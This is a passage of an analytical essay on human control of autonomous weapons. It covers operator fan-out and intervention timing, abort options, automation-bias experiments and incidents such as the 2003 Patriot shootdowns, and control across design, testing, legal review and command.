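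*Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) cites earlier studies in which one operator could command between eight and 12 robots. It describes a search task with simulated robots in which the benefit of adding more levelled off at about eight, but its own work found tasks with no such plateau. A figure for fan-out, the number of robots one operator can command, is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the task.

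Once a munition starts to dive, it needs 11 seconds of the operator's attention and can be left unattended for only four, so the fan-out is (4 + 11) / 11, or about 1.4. In practice, an operator who can comfortably watch 12 munitions while they search can supervise only one during an attack.

This matters because dives may begin close together. With the invented timings, the operator can stop a second munition if its dive begins more than seven seconds after the first. If 12 munitions each dive once, at random times within an hour, the chance that at least two dives begin within seven seconds of each other is about 23 per cent. Real dives are likely to be more clustered than random ones, since munitions searching the same road may all find the same convoy.

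Machines in a swarm coordinate their own movements, so one command can go to dozens of them. This reduces the interaction time per robot and raises fan-out. The best-known trial took place at US Army urban training sites, under a programme run by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, found that one commander could complete missions with 100 ground and air robots without steering them. Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds* compares the commander to a quarterback in American football, who picks a play and makes small adjustments.

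The commander's estimated workload often crossed the threshold for overload, though only for a few minutes at a time. That is short relative to a long mission, but three minutes contain nine 20-second windows. The trial is good evidence that one person can direct a large swarm, but much weaker evidence that the same person could pick out one mistaken attack and stop it. Judging 100 different targets takes far longer than judging one, even though sending a single order to 100 robots takes little longer than sending it to one.

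Swarms also change size as machines crash or join. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, showed 34 volunteers seven-second clips of simulated drones and asked them to name the colour of the one that vanished partway through. Adding or removing a few drones between clips made little difference to accuracy. When the number rose by eight or more, people made more mistakes than when it stayed the same, and several described feeling stressed or panicked. The volunteers were not soldiers, and software could report a lost drone automatically, but a fan-out measured with a steady number of weapons may still be too optimistic for an operator who suddenly takes over a colleague's weapons.

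American civil rules bar a person from flying more than one small drone at a time without a waiver, according to *GURU* (2026), a proposal for automating engineering and drone operations. In November 2026, however, the Pentagon announced progress on software that lets one operator direct a mixed fleet of unmanned vehicles, as Newsroom America reported in *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). An officer involved said the software would reduce operators' workload. It may well do so, but an assessor also needs to know how many of the vehicles can attack at once and how long one person takes to stop them.

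### Oversight as a probability

The window test gives a yes or no for one set of timings, but the same operator will sometimes be quick enough and sometimes not. *SecODD*, the 2026 proposal for network-defence agents, accounts for this by using *P*, the probability that a qualified person overrides the system within a time limit. An organisation must log how long its staff take to override the system, and it passes only if 95 per cent of those times are within the limit. For the most serious actions, two people must approve.

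An armed force could apply the same idea to the munition. The operator must decide by second 16 of the dive, because the command then needs four seconds to arrive and take effect. Suppose that, in exercises, a qualified operator is at the screen 95 per cent of the time, the link works 90 per cent of the time, and the operator decides by the deadline in 80 per cent of cases. If these were independent, the chance of a timely override would be 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80, or about 68 per cent. Roughly a third of mistaken attacks would go ahead even though, according to the operator's manual, an operator can stop them.

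Weak human control is harder to conceal with a number like this than with a statement that the weapon has a human on the loop. The number also helps identify the remedy, since better radios, fuller staffing and slower dives improve different factors. However, *SecODD* was written for cyber defence and tests its method on two imagined incidents, not on a working system. A network defender can often undo a mistake, and the organisation can choose a time limit to suit its staff, whereas a weapon's time limit depends on how far away it starts its attack and how fast it flies.

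The factors are also unlikely to be independent in war. The enemy jams radios during its own attacks, when operators are busiest, so exercises on a quiet range would overestimate *P*. *P* also measures only whether someone can intervene in time, not whether they intervene in the right cases, so an operator who aborted every attack would score very well.

*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* scores time more simply, by the interval between an action becoming observable and becoming irreversible. The score runs from 0 if the two are simultaneous to 1 if the interval is hours or more. This scale suits attacks on computers, but the ship's gun and the diving munition would both score close to 0, although an operator can stop one of them. For weapons, comparing the interval with the time it takes to stop the weapon is more useful.

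### Abort, deactivation and self-destruction

A person who decides to intervene in time also needs a command the weapon can carry out. An abort breaks off the current attack, deactivation stops the weapon from making further attacks, and self-destruction blows it up. Each has different problems in the last seconds of a dive and when the communications link fails.

| Command | Late in a dive | If the link is lost |
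|---|---|---|
| **Abort** | The munition may lack the height or distance to turn away | The command never arrives; the attack continues unless an onboard rule ends it |
| **Deactivation** | The warhead may be safe, but the munition can still crash into the target | The command never arrives; a timer can replace it, but the munition must still come down somewhere |
| **Self-destruction** | Fragments may hit the people the operator meant to save | The command never arrives; a timer can replace it, but sets off the explosion wherever the munition is |

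When a weapon loses contact with its operator, an automatic response can replace the operator's command. Boulanin and Verbruggen cite reports that Trophy, an Israeli system for intercepting rockets, shuts down if it loses contact with its remote operator while mounted on an unmanned vehicle. This prevents unsupervised firing but leaves the vehicle unprotected. Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, similarly suggests that a drone that normally checks its targets with a human operator and other intelligence may have to withdraw if it loses contact and has only its own camera to rely on.

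Automatic responses take time too. Radio contact can drop out briefly, so a munition has to wait before treating silence as a lost link. If it waits ten seconds and then takes three to break off, losing the link in the last 13 seconds of a dive, or the last 780 metres at 60 metres per second, will not stop the attack. A shorter wait would protect more people but would also make the munition abandon more attacks over brief interruptions. If the munition self-destructs on loss of signal, an enemy with a jammer could choose where it explodes.

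An abort may not last, either. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) defines an intervention as a temporary change, after which the automated system takes over again. Its example is a self-parking car whose driver steps in to protect a tree, and it suggests that the car should remember the obstacle. Similarly, if an operator aborts the munition's dive on an ambulance and the munition resumes its search, it may dive on the ambulance again because the vehicle still fits the target profile. An abort should therefore also exclude that vehicle, or the area around it, from further attack.

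### When hours pass between launch and strike

A three-hour flight gives people no time to intervene if the munition sends back no pictures and nobody else is watching the area, because that time starts only when someone receives a first cue that they may need to act.

The information behind the launch decision goes out of date while the munition searches. Suppose the search lasts three hours, and the commander has checked the valley road for ten kilometres in both directions and found no civilian traffic. A bus travelling at 60 kilometres an hour could arrive from beyond the checked stretch after ten minutes. For the remaining two hours and fifty minutes, the commander would be relying on luck or on knowledge of the local traffic. To keep the judgement current, someone would have to keep watching the road, or the munition would have to stop searching after ten minutes.

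Devitt compares control over a weapon to archery. A skilled archer allows for the wind and waits for a lull, but can't guide the arrow after releasing it. Control depends on how long the decision takes to have its effect and on what might change in the meantime. Devitt observes that for most of the history of long-range weapons, people have regarded harm caused by a change after launch as terrible but not immoral, if those who fired did their best. That view is reasonable for an arrow, or for a shell in flight for half a minute, but much less convincing for a munition that somebody chose to send out for three hours without a camera link.

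The weapon might call off the attack by itself. Devitt imagines a child walking into a building that a projectile is about to hit, and considers it just if the projectile can abort on its own. This would work without a link and faster than any operator. A needless abort would also do less harm than a missed one, since it wastes a munition rather than killing a child. But the weapon would have to recognise the child with the same sensors that may have misjudged the target. An automatic abort is therefore worth adding, but people can't count on it to detect what the rest of the weapon has missed.

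### Does a very short window rule out meaningful control?

Critics of fast weapons argue that control requires deliberation, which takes time. Peter Asaro wrote in 2012 that a person who verifies targets and starts lethal force must have enough time to deliberate, as well as adequate training and information. Devitt, in a later chapter on command, accepts part of this argument, noting that training can speed up practised responses, such as a fighter pilot's, but not slow, reflective reasoning. According to *Human-controllable AI* (2025), the window for effective intervention in fast systems is often only a few seconds or even milliseconds. An operator with so little time can at most react. A stop button that no one can use in time is not evidence of control, and having one may make it harder to notice that control is missing.

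This is persuasive about control during the attack, but the usual reply is that people can deliberate beforehand. Devitt proposes an "advance control directive", modelled on the documents in which patients list the treatments they would refuse if they could no longer speak for themselves. Before deployment, commanders would study a fast weapon's decisions in slowed-down simulations and settle what it may do. Devitt acknowledges that the patients' documents are a mixed precedent, because there is plenty of evidence that they often fail to affect what matters.

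Advance control is most plausible for the ship's gun, which has only a few rules for selecting a target. The object must be approaching, on course to hit, and within a range of speeds that the crew can adjust. Boulanin and Verbruggen add that crews generally update air-defence systems with the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft to define zones where it is safe to fire. These precautions cover most of what could go wrong in the next few minutes on the open sea, but they cover less near a harbour, where debris could hit people on a crowded quay. Schuster says that large pieces of a destroyed missile can fly up to 500 metres.

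Vehicle protection systems show that the setting matters more than the speed. They react faster than the ship's gun but work on land, often close to infantry and civilians, and many fire explosive rounds. Boulanin and Verbruggen reported in 2017 that the American military was worried about danger to bystanders, although Trophy reportedly caused no civilian casualties in Gaza in 2014. A commander could reasonably switch such a system on in an empty desert and off in a market street, even though a person would have equally little time to intervene in both places.

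Hepworth and colleagues find it paradoxical to acquire autonomous weapons and then limit them to meet requirements for human control. Their objection is reasonable for a gun that has four seconds to save a ship, since making every shot wait for a person would defeat the gun's purpose. It does not apply to the loitering munition, whose dive is short because its designers and operators chose the speed, the distance and the lack of a pause before the attack. They could have had it circle for another minute while somebody looked at the picture.

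## Whether supervisors notice errors and act on them

An extra minute to study the picture helps only if the operator looks for mistakes and stops the attack after finding one. People with the authority and time to stop a machine often let its errors through, for several reasons.

### How supervision fails

Automation bias occurs when people rely on a machine's output instead of examining the evidence themselves, because checking takes effort. They may then follow wrong advice (an error of commission) or miss a problem because no alarm went off (an error of omission). The loitering munition's operator would make an error of commission by approving a strike on a farm lorry that the software had labelled an armoured vehicle, and an error of omission by overlooking an ambulance because the software hadn't flagged it.

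People become less vigilant when little happens. Devitt, in the chapter on command, explains that the brain is less active in monotonous surroundings, so the mind wanders and people put in less effort. This can happen quickly to drivers. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, describe the first fatal American crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016. The driver had been watching a film and ignored several alerts to keep hold of the wheel, and the software failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky. Shortly before the crash, Tesla's president had tested the system and admitted missing exits while absorbed in emails and calls. An operator who watches the munition search an empty valley for three hours has a similar job to a driver supervising Autopilot.

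Overload, by contrast, occurs when more items arrive than a person can examine, so each gets less attention. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* gives the example of a fighter pilot whose accompanying drone supplies a list of targets during a battle. The software has wrongly tagged a civilian aircraft on the list as a threat, and the pilot may not notice in the rush.

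A supervisor can also lose situational awareness, which *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* describes as lacking enough context to intervene correctly. The munition's operator might study the picture carefully and still approve a strike on the valley road because nobody mentioned the noon convoy of buses at the handover.

Deference to a superior can remove the check altogether, because a person who assumes the superior has already made the judgement, or who fears contradicting them, may carry out an order without examining it. Cummings and Guerlain, in *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, describe how this can happen with the Tactical Tomahawk, a US Navy cruise missile that commanders can redirect in flight. A controller would normally compare the available missiles before choosing one. If a higher authority orders a particular missile against a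 particular target, the controller skips the comparison and only enters the commands. This is often sensible, because the commander may know more. But if the commander relied on the same faulty computer output that the controller sees, nobody has checked it.

The right remedy depends on which of these failures has occurred, because a louder alarm may rouse a bored operator but will make things worse for an overloaded one.

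### What experiments have measured

Cummings and Guerlain tested a paper version of the Tomahawk controller's display on 64 engineering students, who had about 90 minutes of training and had to pass a quiz. Each student chose a missile to send against a newly discovered target, once with the computer's ranking of the three possible missiles and once without it. For half of the students, a separate piece of intelligence that the computer could not take into account made its top recommendation wrong.

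The ranking made the students significantly faster, whether or not it was right. They chose the wrong missile significantly more often when the ranking was wrong, though Cummings and Guerlain caution that this doesn't prove the ranking caused the errors. The students made only two decisions, on paper rather than in combat, but a ranked list would also draw real controllers' attention away from whatever it leaves out.

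*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a much larger experiment on how readily people change their minds. In it, 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, looked at partly hidden aircraft for seven or ten seconds each and judged whether they belonged to their own side or the enemy. An adviser, described as either an AI or a human analyst, then offered an identification that was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer. After AI advice, the chance of switching was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, peaked at 25 per cent for those with a modest amount, and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most.

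The figures count switches to right answers as well as to wrong ones, so the curve does not measure automation bias alone. The participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, when guessing would have produced 2.5, so they had good reason to take advice.

In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the task in 2025 with 236 cadets from West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where a careful look could settle the answer, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of all rounds with AI advice, and the civilians in 9.0 per cent. The rates were 8.3 and 18.2 per cent when the comparison included only the rounds in which the AI was wrong and adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and familiarity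 with AI.

This evidence about future officers is encouraging but limited. The cadets knew that they were taking part in a survey, faced no enemy and made only ten decisions. The experiment also could not detect errors of omission, because participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, but they appear to have counted everyone who didn't switch answers, including people whose first answer was already right.

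Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) found far more deference in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. They ran a simulated drone mission with 135 people in a laboratory and 423 online. Participants saw eight aerial images for 0.65 seconds each, with a symbol marking each place as holding enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to recall which symbol it had. A robot agreed or disagreed at random. Participants could then change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

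When the robot disagreed, people reversed their identification in 58 per cent of cases in the laboratory and 67 per cent online. Accuracy in those rounds fell from 72 to 54 per cent in the laboratory and from 65 to 41 per cent online, which is worse than guessing at random. The robot had told participants that it could make mistakes. Its appearance mattered little, since people changed their answers 65 per cent of the time even when the machine gave its answer in a text box.

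Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that the task does not resemble real military procedures. Their drone participants also had only a fading memory to check against the robot's confident answer, whereas the cadets could compare the aircraft's wings and tail with a guide. A supervisor who can look at the evidence again is probably much harder to mislead, though the comparison is only suggestive because the participants and the ways of counting also differed. It fits the finding that the drone participants who deferred to the robot had been less confident of their first answer.

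Deference also affects judgements that have no correct answer. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US military cadets worked for three months with an adviser, which was a robot for 41 of them and a person for 21. The cadets then chose how to divide deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imagined war. When the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, which in this scenario meant sacrificing the civilians, 30 cadets changed their answer, in almost the same proportion for the robot and the human. After the adviser recommended the opposite, 28 of those 30 changed again.

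Every cadet received advice, so some might have changed their answers simply because someone asked them again. If the effect is real, it matters most for proportionality, where a commander has to weigh lives and can't look up the answer. It would also mean that months of familiarity do not stop a machine's advice from influencing people.

None of these experiments covers what happens when people work with a machine that is nearly always right. According to a review that Kahn and colleagues cite, people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varies. Improving the software may therefore make supervisors less likely to catch its remaining errors. Suppose a classifier is wrong about 10 targets in every 100 and its supervisors catch six of the errors, leaving four wrong attacks. An improved version is wrong about only two, but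 its supervisors have become less vigilant and catch one error in ten, leaving 1.8 wrong attacks. Supervisors now prevent only 0.2 wrong attacks per 100 targets instead of six. An assessor should report both how many wrong attacks occur and how many supervisors prevent, because a lower error rate is good for civilians but doesn't show whether anyone is in control.

### Too much trust: the Patriot in 2003

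Early in the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery's software classified a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery's crew believed the missile was heading for them and fired on the system's recommendation, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*. Brookings dates this to 22 March 2003, and The Cove, an Australian Army site, to 23 March. Less than two weeks later, a Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had classified as a ballistic missile. MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) identifies the dead as Kevin Main and David Williams, the Tornado's crew, and Nathan White, the American pilot. In a third incident, a US jet fired on a Patriot radar.

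*Not by widgets alone*, in Armed Forces Journal, reports that American Patriot units fired on 11 targets in that phase of the war, nine of them ballistic missiles and the other two the friendly aircraft. A crew that simply trusted the machine would have been right nine times out of 11, which helps explain why the habit of trusting it was hard to break.

The Patriot has an automatic mode, in which it fires unless someone halts it, and a semi-automatic mode, in which it identifies and ranks threats but a person must order the shot. Kahn and colleagues (2024) point out that in some of these incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the attack on the misidentified aircraft. Requiring the crew's consent gave them more control than a veto would have, but it didn't prevent these attacks.

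The US Army had prepared its crews badly for using that power. Its 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default because a ballistic missile leaves very little time to decide, but this default was dangerous in airspace full of friendly aircraft. Crews trained by rote drill instead of practising judgement, and the Patriot's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War encouraged them to trust it. A review by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, also criticised the displays, the software and the operating procedures, which did not suit the mission.

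Horowitz and Kahn also mention machine failures, in the automated tracking and in the equipment that sends an aircraft a radio challenge to check whether it is friendly. CNAS describes the causes as a complex mix of human and machine failures. Better software might have prevented both shootdowns, but a person was there in case the software failed.

### Too little trust: the USS Vincennes in 1988

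The US Navy's Aegis system has very similar automatic functions, but the Navy uses it differently. Several sailors take part in identifying an aircraft, even in an automatic mode, and the Navy teaches them that the equipment can fail.

This scepticism did not prevent the crew of the USS *Vincennes* from shooting down Iran Air Flight 655. They were already fighting Iranian vessels when the airliner took off. Intelligence reports had warned of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS *Stark*, a year earlier. According to Kahn and colleagues' 2024 account, Aegis correctly identified the airliner as a civilian aircraft that was climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft descending as an attacker might.

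It is less clear how the crew responded to the correct information. The 2024 account suggests that they did not recognise it. The 2026 paper on the West Point cadets, which shares only its first author with the 2024 account, describes the crew as rejecting the information and relying on their own judgement under extreme stress. If they did not register the altitude reading, they had lost situational awareness and needed a clearer display or fewer simultaneous tasks. If they saw the reading but did not believe it, they were showing algorithm aversion, the tendency to discount a machine's output even when it is reliable, and a clearer display might have made no difference.

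An independent second source of information, such as a radio call to an air traffic controller or another ship's radar track, might have helped both the Patriot crews and the crew of the *Vincennes*. Telling crews to trust machines less would have helped with the Patriot, but the *Vincennes* crew needed the opposite advice. Neither is useful as a general rule, because a crew can't know in advance which advice applies.

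Both crews also thought they were under attack, and both resolved their doubt by firing. A 1991 Navy training manual, published three years after the airliner was destroyed, still told sailors to assume an aircraft was an enemy if they were short of time and had received no correct reply from it. This protects the ship but reverses the legal presumption of civilian status in cases of doubt. Requiring human approval does little for civilians if the people who approve attacks have learned to shoot when in doubt. The USS *Gettysburg* incident in 2024 shows that the problem persists.

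### Machine-nominated targets in Gaza and Iran

Armed forces now also use software to propose targets for ordinary strikes. These programs are decision aids, not autonomous weapons, because people decide whether to attack and then send an aircraft or a missile. But if the person approving a target doesn't really check it, the software has in effect chosen who is attacked.

In Gaza, the Israeli military has used two programs, Gospel and Lavender, to recommend targets and search large databases of suspected combatants. Early reports said that officers had only seconds to approve each strike on a target from Lavender. Kahn and colleagues, relying on later reporting by *The Washington Post*, think this was probably incorrect. They think the military's use of Lavender reflected how confident its commanders required an identification to be. The Israeli military has denied using AI to identify militants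 and says that its systems are only tools for analysts, who must verify each target independently.

These accounts differ on who made the crucial decision. If officers approved strikes within seconds, the individual check was weak, and more time might have helped. But if commanders had decided that a certain confidence level was enough, an analyst who approved every target above it was following policy rather than showing automation bias. Ten more minutes would change little unless the analyst could also reject a target that met the threshold. An assessor would therefore need to know what error rate the commanders accepted, what evidence analysts saw besides the software's output, and how many nominations the analysts rejected.

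In the 2026 war against Iran, US Central Command reportedly made extensive use of the Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sources and helps identify targets. Kahn and colleagues cite reports that senior commanders received information in minutes that had once taken hours or days, and that this helped the United States attack thousands of targets in a short time. Before the war, an American army corps using Maven had needed 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

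Speed and staffing figures do not measure how long anyone examined a target. If most of the 2,000 people had been copying data from one system to another, Maven may have removed only drudgery and left officers more time to think. But some of them may have noticed mistakes in each other's work, and those checks would have disappeared with the jobs. In either war, the risk comes from standing procedures as well as individual bias, since a procedure can require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy justifies.

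### What helps supervisors

How a display presents advice is one of the easier things to change. After their experiment, Cummings and Guerlain decided that the next version of the Tomahawk display would show which missiles could reach a target but not rank them. They cite research in which pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft did better with a decision aid than without one when its advice was accurate, and worse when it was wrong. Those researchers recommended that imperfect aids present information about the situation instead of telling pilots what to do. For the munition, that would mean showing the operator the picture, the features that matched the profile and the features that did not, without a flashing "target confirmed".

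A display should also show uncertainty. Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* warns that interfaces that hide uncertainty make intervention "more symbolic than substantive". A general disclaimer is not enough, because people followed Holbrook and colleagues' robot even though it told them it was fallible. Warnings need to describe the specific case, such as "smoke covers half of this object". More warnings can also confuse people. When Air France Flight 447 stalled over the Atlantic in 2009, so many alerts went off that the pilots struggled to recognise what was happening.

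Alerts have had limited success in keeping bored people attentive. Tesla recalled two million cars in December 2023 and updated their software with more prominent alerts and a penalty for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. American regulators opened an investigation into the update four months later. Devitt describes a different approach, used on an uncrewed surveillance vessel called the Bluebottle. The system condenses uneventful hours and calls for a person's attention when something changes. This suits people better than staring at an empty sea, but it relies on the machine to recognise what deserves attention, so supervisors may make errors of omission by missing events it fails to flag.

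Training looks promising, though it isn't clear which part of it works. The West Point cadets had studied AI and military decision-making, but they were also better at the task, with 77 per cent correct in practice against 52 per cent for the civilians. The groups still differed after adjustment for this, but in that analysis neither practice scores nor familiarity with AI predicted who would follow wrong advice. The cadets did respond to how well the adviser had been tested. They switched in 8.5 per cent of rounds when told it had been tested extensively and in 4.6 per cent when told it was still in testing, whereas the civilians' rate hardly changed. Horowitz and Kahn's curve suggests that a brief introduction to AI might even make people more willing to follow it. Training should therefore include practice on the particular system, with cases in which it fails.

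A common proposal is to make people think before they see the machine's answer. Holbrook and colleagues suggest requiring deliberation first, or showing advice only on request, and cite an experiment in which such measures reduced overtrust when people planned healthy meals. But in their own study, participants had already committed to an answer before the robot gave its own, and most of them changed it when the robot's answer differed. Recording a first judgement probably helps mainly when the person can go back to the evidence.

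A second check needs to be independent of the first. If two reviewers each catch 60 per cent of wrong nominations and their mistakes are unrelated, together they will catch 84 per cent, because the second catches 60 per cent of those the first missed. If both look at the same misleading image, the second may add almost nothing. Separate evidence, such as another sensor or a recent report from the ground, is therefore more useful than a second person's approval. The second reviewer should also decide before learning what the first one thought, particularly if the first is a superior officer.

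The case for workload limits rests largely on how long a proper check takes. If it takes 15 minutes, a reviewer can examine 24 targets in a six-hour shift. If the software nominates 200 targets in that time, the reviewer has less than two minutes for each. With a fixed limit on nominations per reviewer, a commander must openly choose between assigning more reviewers and attacking fewer targets. Without a limit, the checks get shorter, but the records still show that a person approved every target.

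### Measuring supervision

The most direct test is to plant errors and count how many the supervisors notice and stop. Suppose an armed force runs an exercise with 200 target nominations, of which 20 are deliberately wrong. An operator notices 12 of the errors (60 per cent) but stops only nine of the attacks (45 per cent), because a senior officer has already endorsed the other three. The operator also wrongly rejects nine of the 180 sound nominations (5 per cent). The test counts wrongful rejections because an operator who refused every nomination would otherwise score well.

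| Measure | Failure it can expose |
|---|---|
| Share of planted errors caught, with and without the machine's advice | Automation bias |
| Share of sound nominations rejected | Too little trust in the machine |
| Share of noticed errors on which the operator acts, with and without a superior's endorsement | Deference |
| Catch rate in the first and last hours of a shift | Fading vigilance |
| Catch rate at normal and peak workload | Overload |
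| Correct answers about nearby civilians and friendly forces when the exercise pauses | Loss of situational awareness |

People also miss errors when they work without a machine's advice, so an assessor should compare operators' performance with and without it. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), a study of civilians using AI agents, found similar patterns of missed defects when people worked without an agent. It also reports separate catch rates for different types of defect, and found that even experts can miss subtle errors. An assessor should likewise measure catch rates for each type of error, since an operator who catches obvious errors, such as a school bus labelled as a tank, may still approve an attack on a civilian truck of a model that the army also uses.

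Small exercises can give false reassurance. If an operator stops nine of 20 wrong attacks, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 23 to 68 per cent. Even an operator who stops all 20 could plausibly miss about one error in six over the long run. The planted errors should also be rare enough to resemble real operations, because people who expect a mistake every few minutes stay alert. If one nomination in 100 is wrong, it takes 2,000 nominations to include 20 errors. That is a lot for a single exercise, but an armed force could add planted errors to routine training over several months, as long as no planted target could reach a live weapon.

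The results need to come from logs of what operators looked at and did, rather than from operators' own accounts. In the civilian study, some participants said they would be more involved in the work than they turned out to be. Similarly, an operator who has approved hundreds of targets may sincerely remember checking them without having done so.

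## Control exercised before launch and across the weapon's life

A log of what an operator looked at covers only the last hours of a weapon's life. By then, engineers have chosen its training data, lawyers have approved the weapon and a commander has decided where it will search.

Lena Trabucco, a specialist in international law, uses an imagined case to show why these earlier decisions matter in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. An armed drone detects enemy soldiers in a vehicle, predicts that they will reach a residential area in 15 seconds, and requests permission to strike. An operator is still deliberating when the drone fires with one second left, killing six noncombatants. A debate about the operator's control would miss the decisions of the person who designed the drone to fire if no answer came and the planner who authorised its use in remote areas.

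### Who decides what, from design to review

In 2018 the GGE divided a weapon's life into six phases: early study, research and development, acquisition, deployment, use and post-use. The table uses slightly different stages. It separates testing from legal review, both part of acquisition, because different people carry them out.

| Stage | Who decides | What they can fix or limit | What they cannot foresee | Record that would show control |
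|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Design and training data** | Engineers, data scientists, officials who set requirements | Target profile, thresholds, defaults, display | Where users will send the weapon | Contents and known gaps of the data; who chose each threshold, and why |
| **Testing** | Test engineers, military evaluators | Faults; the conditions in which the weapon is reliable | Situations nobody thought to test | Test plan, all results including failures, software version |
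| **Legal review** | Government lawyers and technical advisers | Whether the weapon may enter service, and on what conditions | The facts of a particular attack | Written decision, its conditions, the tests it relied on |
| **Commander's authorisation** | Commander and planning staff | Target type, area, duration, number of attacks | What changes after launch | Signed order with an expiry time; the information available when the commander signed |
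| **Operation** | Operators | Recall, abort or adjustment, if the link works | Whatever the sensors do not show | Logs of pictures, commands and response times |
| **Review and updates** | Investigators, engineers, commanders | Withdrawal, tighter limits, corrected software | Side effects of the correction | Strike assessment, list of changes, repeated tests |

*AI-Enabled Autonomous Weapons and Human Control* (2025), Trabucco's three-part series in *International Law Studies*, examines designers, commanders and operators in turn. It treats human control as judgements that people make throughout the weapon's life, rather than a single act such as pulling a trigger.

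Designers make choices with legal consequences, whether or not they mean to. If the loitering munition's engineers train its classifier on thousands of pictures of armoured vehicles and very few of farm machinery, they increase the risk that it will attack a tractor. In a summary of the series for Just Security, Trabucco therefore recommends involving legal advisers from the beginning. Designers also influence operators, who could respond differently to a display that shows a 95 per cent probability that a target is an enemy than to one that stresses the 5 per cent probability that it isn't.

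The Pentagon's directive requires rigorous verification and validation, and realistic testing in relevant environments, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*. Verification checks that a system meets its specification, and validation checks that it does what its users need. Even if a munition makes no wrong attack in 300 independent trials, its true error rate could plausibly be as high as 1 per cent. That figure applies only to conditions like those in the trials, so trials in summer are a poor guide to how the munition will perform in snow.

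The legal review under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I comes next. Reviewers assess whether a weapon's use would be unlawful "in some or all circumstances", so they can approve it for some uses and not others. They might approve the munition for use against warships at sea but not against vehicles near farms. However, they can't know the facts of each later attack, so their approval does not make every attack lawful.

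In the Modern War Institute article, Trabucco argues that the law of armed conflict does not explicitly require human control, and that little suggests it is a legal obligation if a weapon passes its review. Whether this argument holds depends on what the reviewers assumed. If they approved a munition because commanders would use it only over open sea, the commander's limits are part of what makes it lawful. Outsiders usually can't check such assumptions, because Article 36 does not oblige states to publish their reviews.

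Commanders decide whether to use the weapon, and then where, for how long and against what. Trabucco thinks people often overlook this form of control, and that it can have more effect than a last-minute intervention. Commanders need to know how the weapon fails. For example, if nobody has told them that the training data contained few tractors, they may not know to keep the munition away from farms. They do not need to write code, just as they do not need to know the physics of a bullet.

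Operators guide the weapon by authorising adjustments, observe it, and stop attacks that go wrong. In Just Security, Trabucco suggests that they may still have less control than designers or commanders, partly because human attention and speed are limited. This is convincing for a munition that sends back no pictures, since its operators can only recall it, but less so for the small attack drone, whose operator chooses the individual vehicle and so makes a more specific decision about the strike than any designer or commander.

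The number of operators also matters. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, cite a formula by Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke for staffing robots safely:

people needed = vehicles + payloads + 1

The extra person is a safety officer. One munition with one payload would need three people, and 12 such munitions would need 25. The fan-out formula suggested that one operator could watch 12 munitions while they searched. Murphy and Burke's figure is higher because they wanted enough people to notice anomalies and errors, not just to keep the machines working.

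After a weapon is used, investigators should establish what it hit and tell its designers. This step is easy to neglect. If the munition sends back no pictures, somebody has to send another aircraft to look, or the designers may never learn about the mistakes they most need to correct.

Boulanin and colleagues object to treating all these stages as equally important. They would start from a specific attack, ask what its users must be able to know and do, and then work backwards to the design, tests and training needed. In their view, control at earlier stages cannot replace control at the point of use. But much of the control at the point of use can consist of limits that people set just before launch.

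### Limits that stand in for live supervision

The joint project between SIPRI and the Red Cross, which Boulanin and colleagues report, divides control measures into three kinds:

- limits on the weapon, such as its types of target, its area and duration of operation, its effects, and fail-safes that deactivate it if it leaves its boundary or malfunctions;
- control of the environment, by choosing a place without civilians or keeping them out with exclusion zones, barriers and warnings;
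- human–machine interaction, which lets trained people supervise the weapon, intervene and deactivate it.

The first two can partly replace the third. A supervisor is there to deal with events the commander did not expect, and limits make such events rarer or less harmful. A rough estimate of the false alarms during a flight shows how:

expected false alarms = *r* × *t* × *f*

Here *r* is the number of civilian objects that enter the search area each hour, *t* is the length of the search in hours, and *f* is the proportion of those objects that the software wrongly flags. A smaller or emptier area reduces *r*, a shorter search reduces *t*, and a target type that resembles few civilian objects reduces *f*. A limit on the number of attacks changes none of these but prevents a weapon from repeating its mistakes. The loitering munition has this limit built in because it destroys itself in its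 first strike, but a drone with six bombs does not. A commander who launches 50 munitions needs a limit for the whole group.

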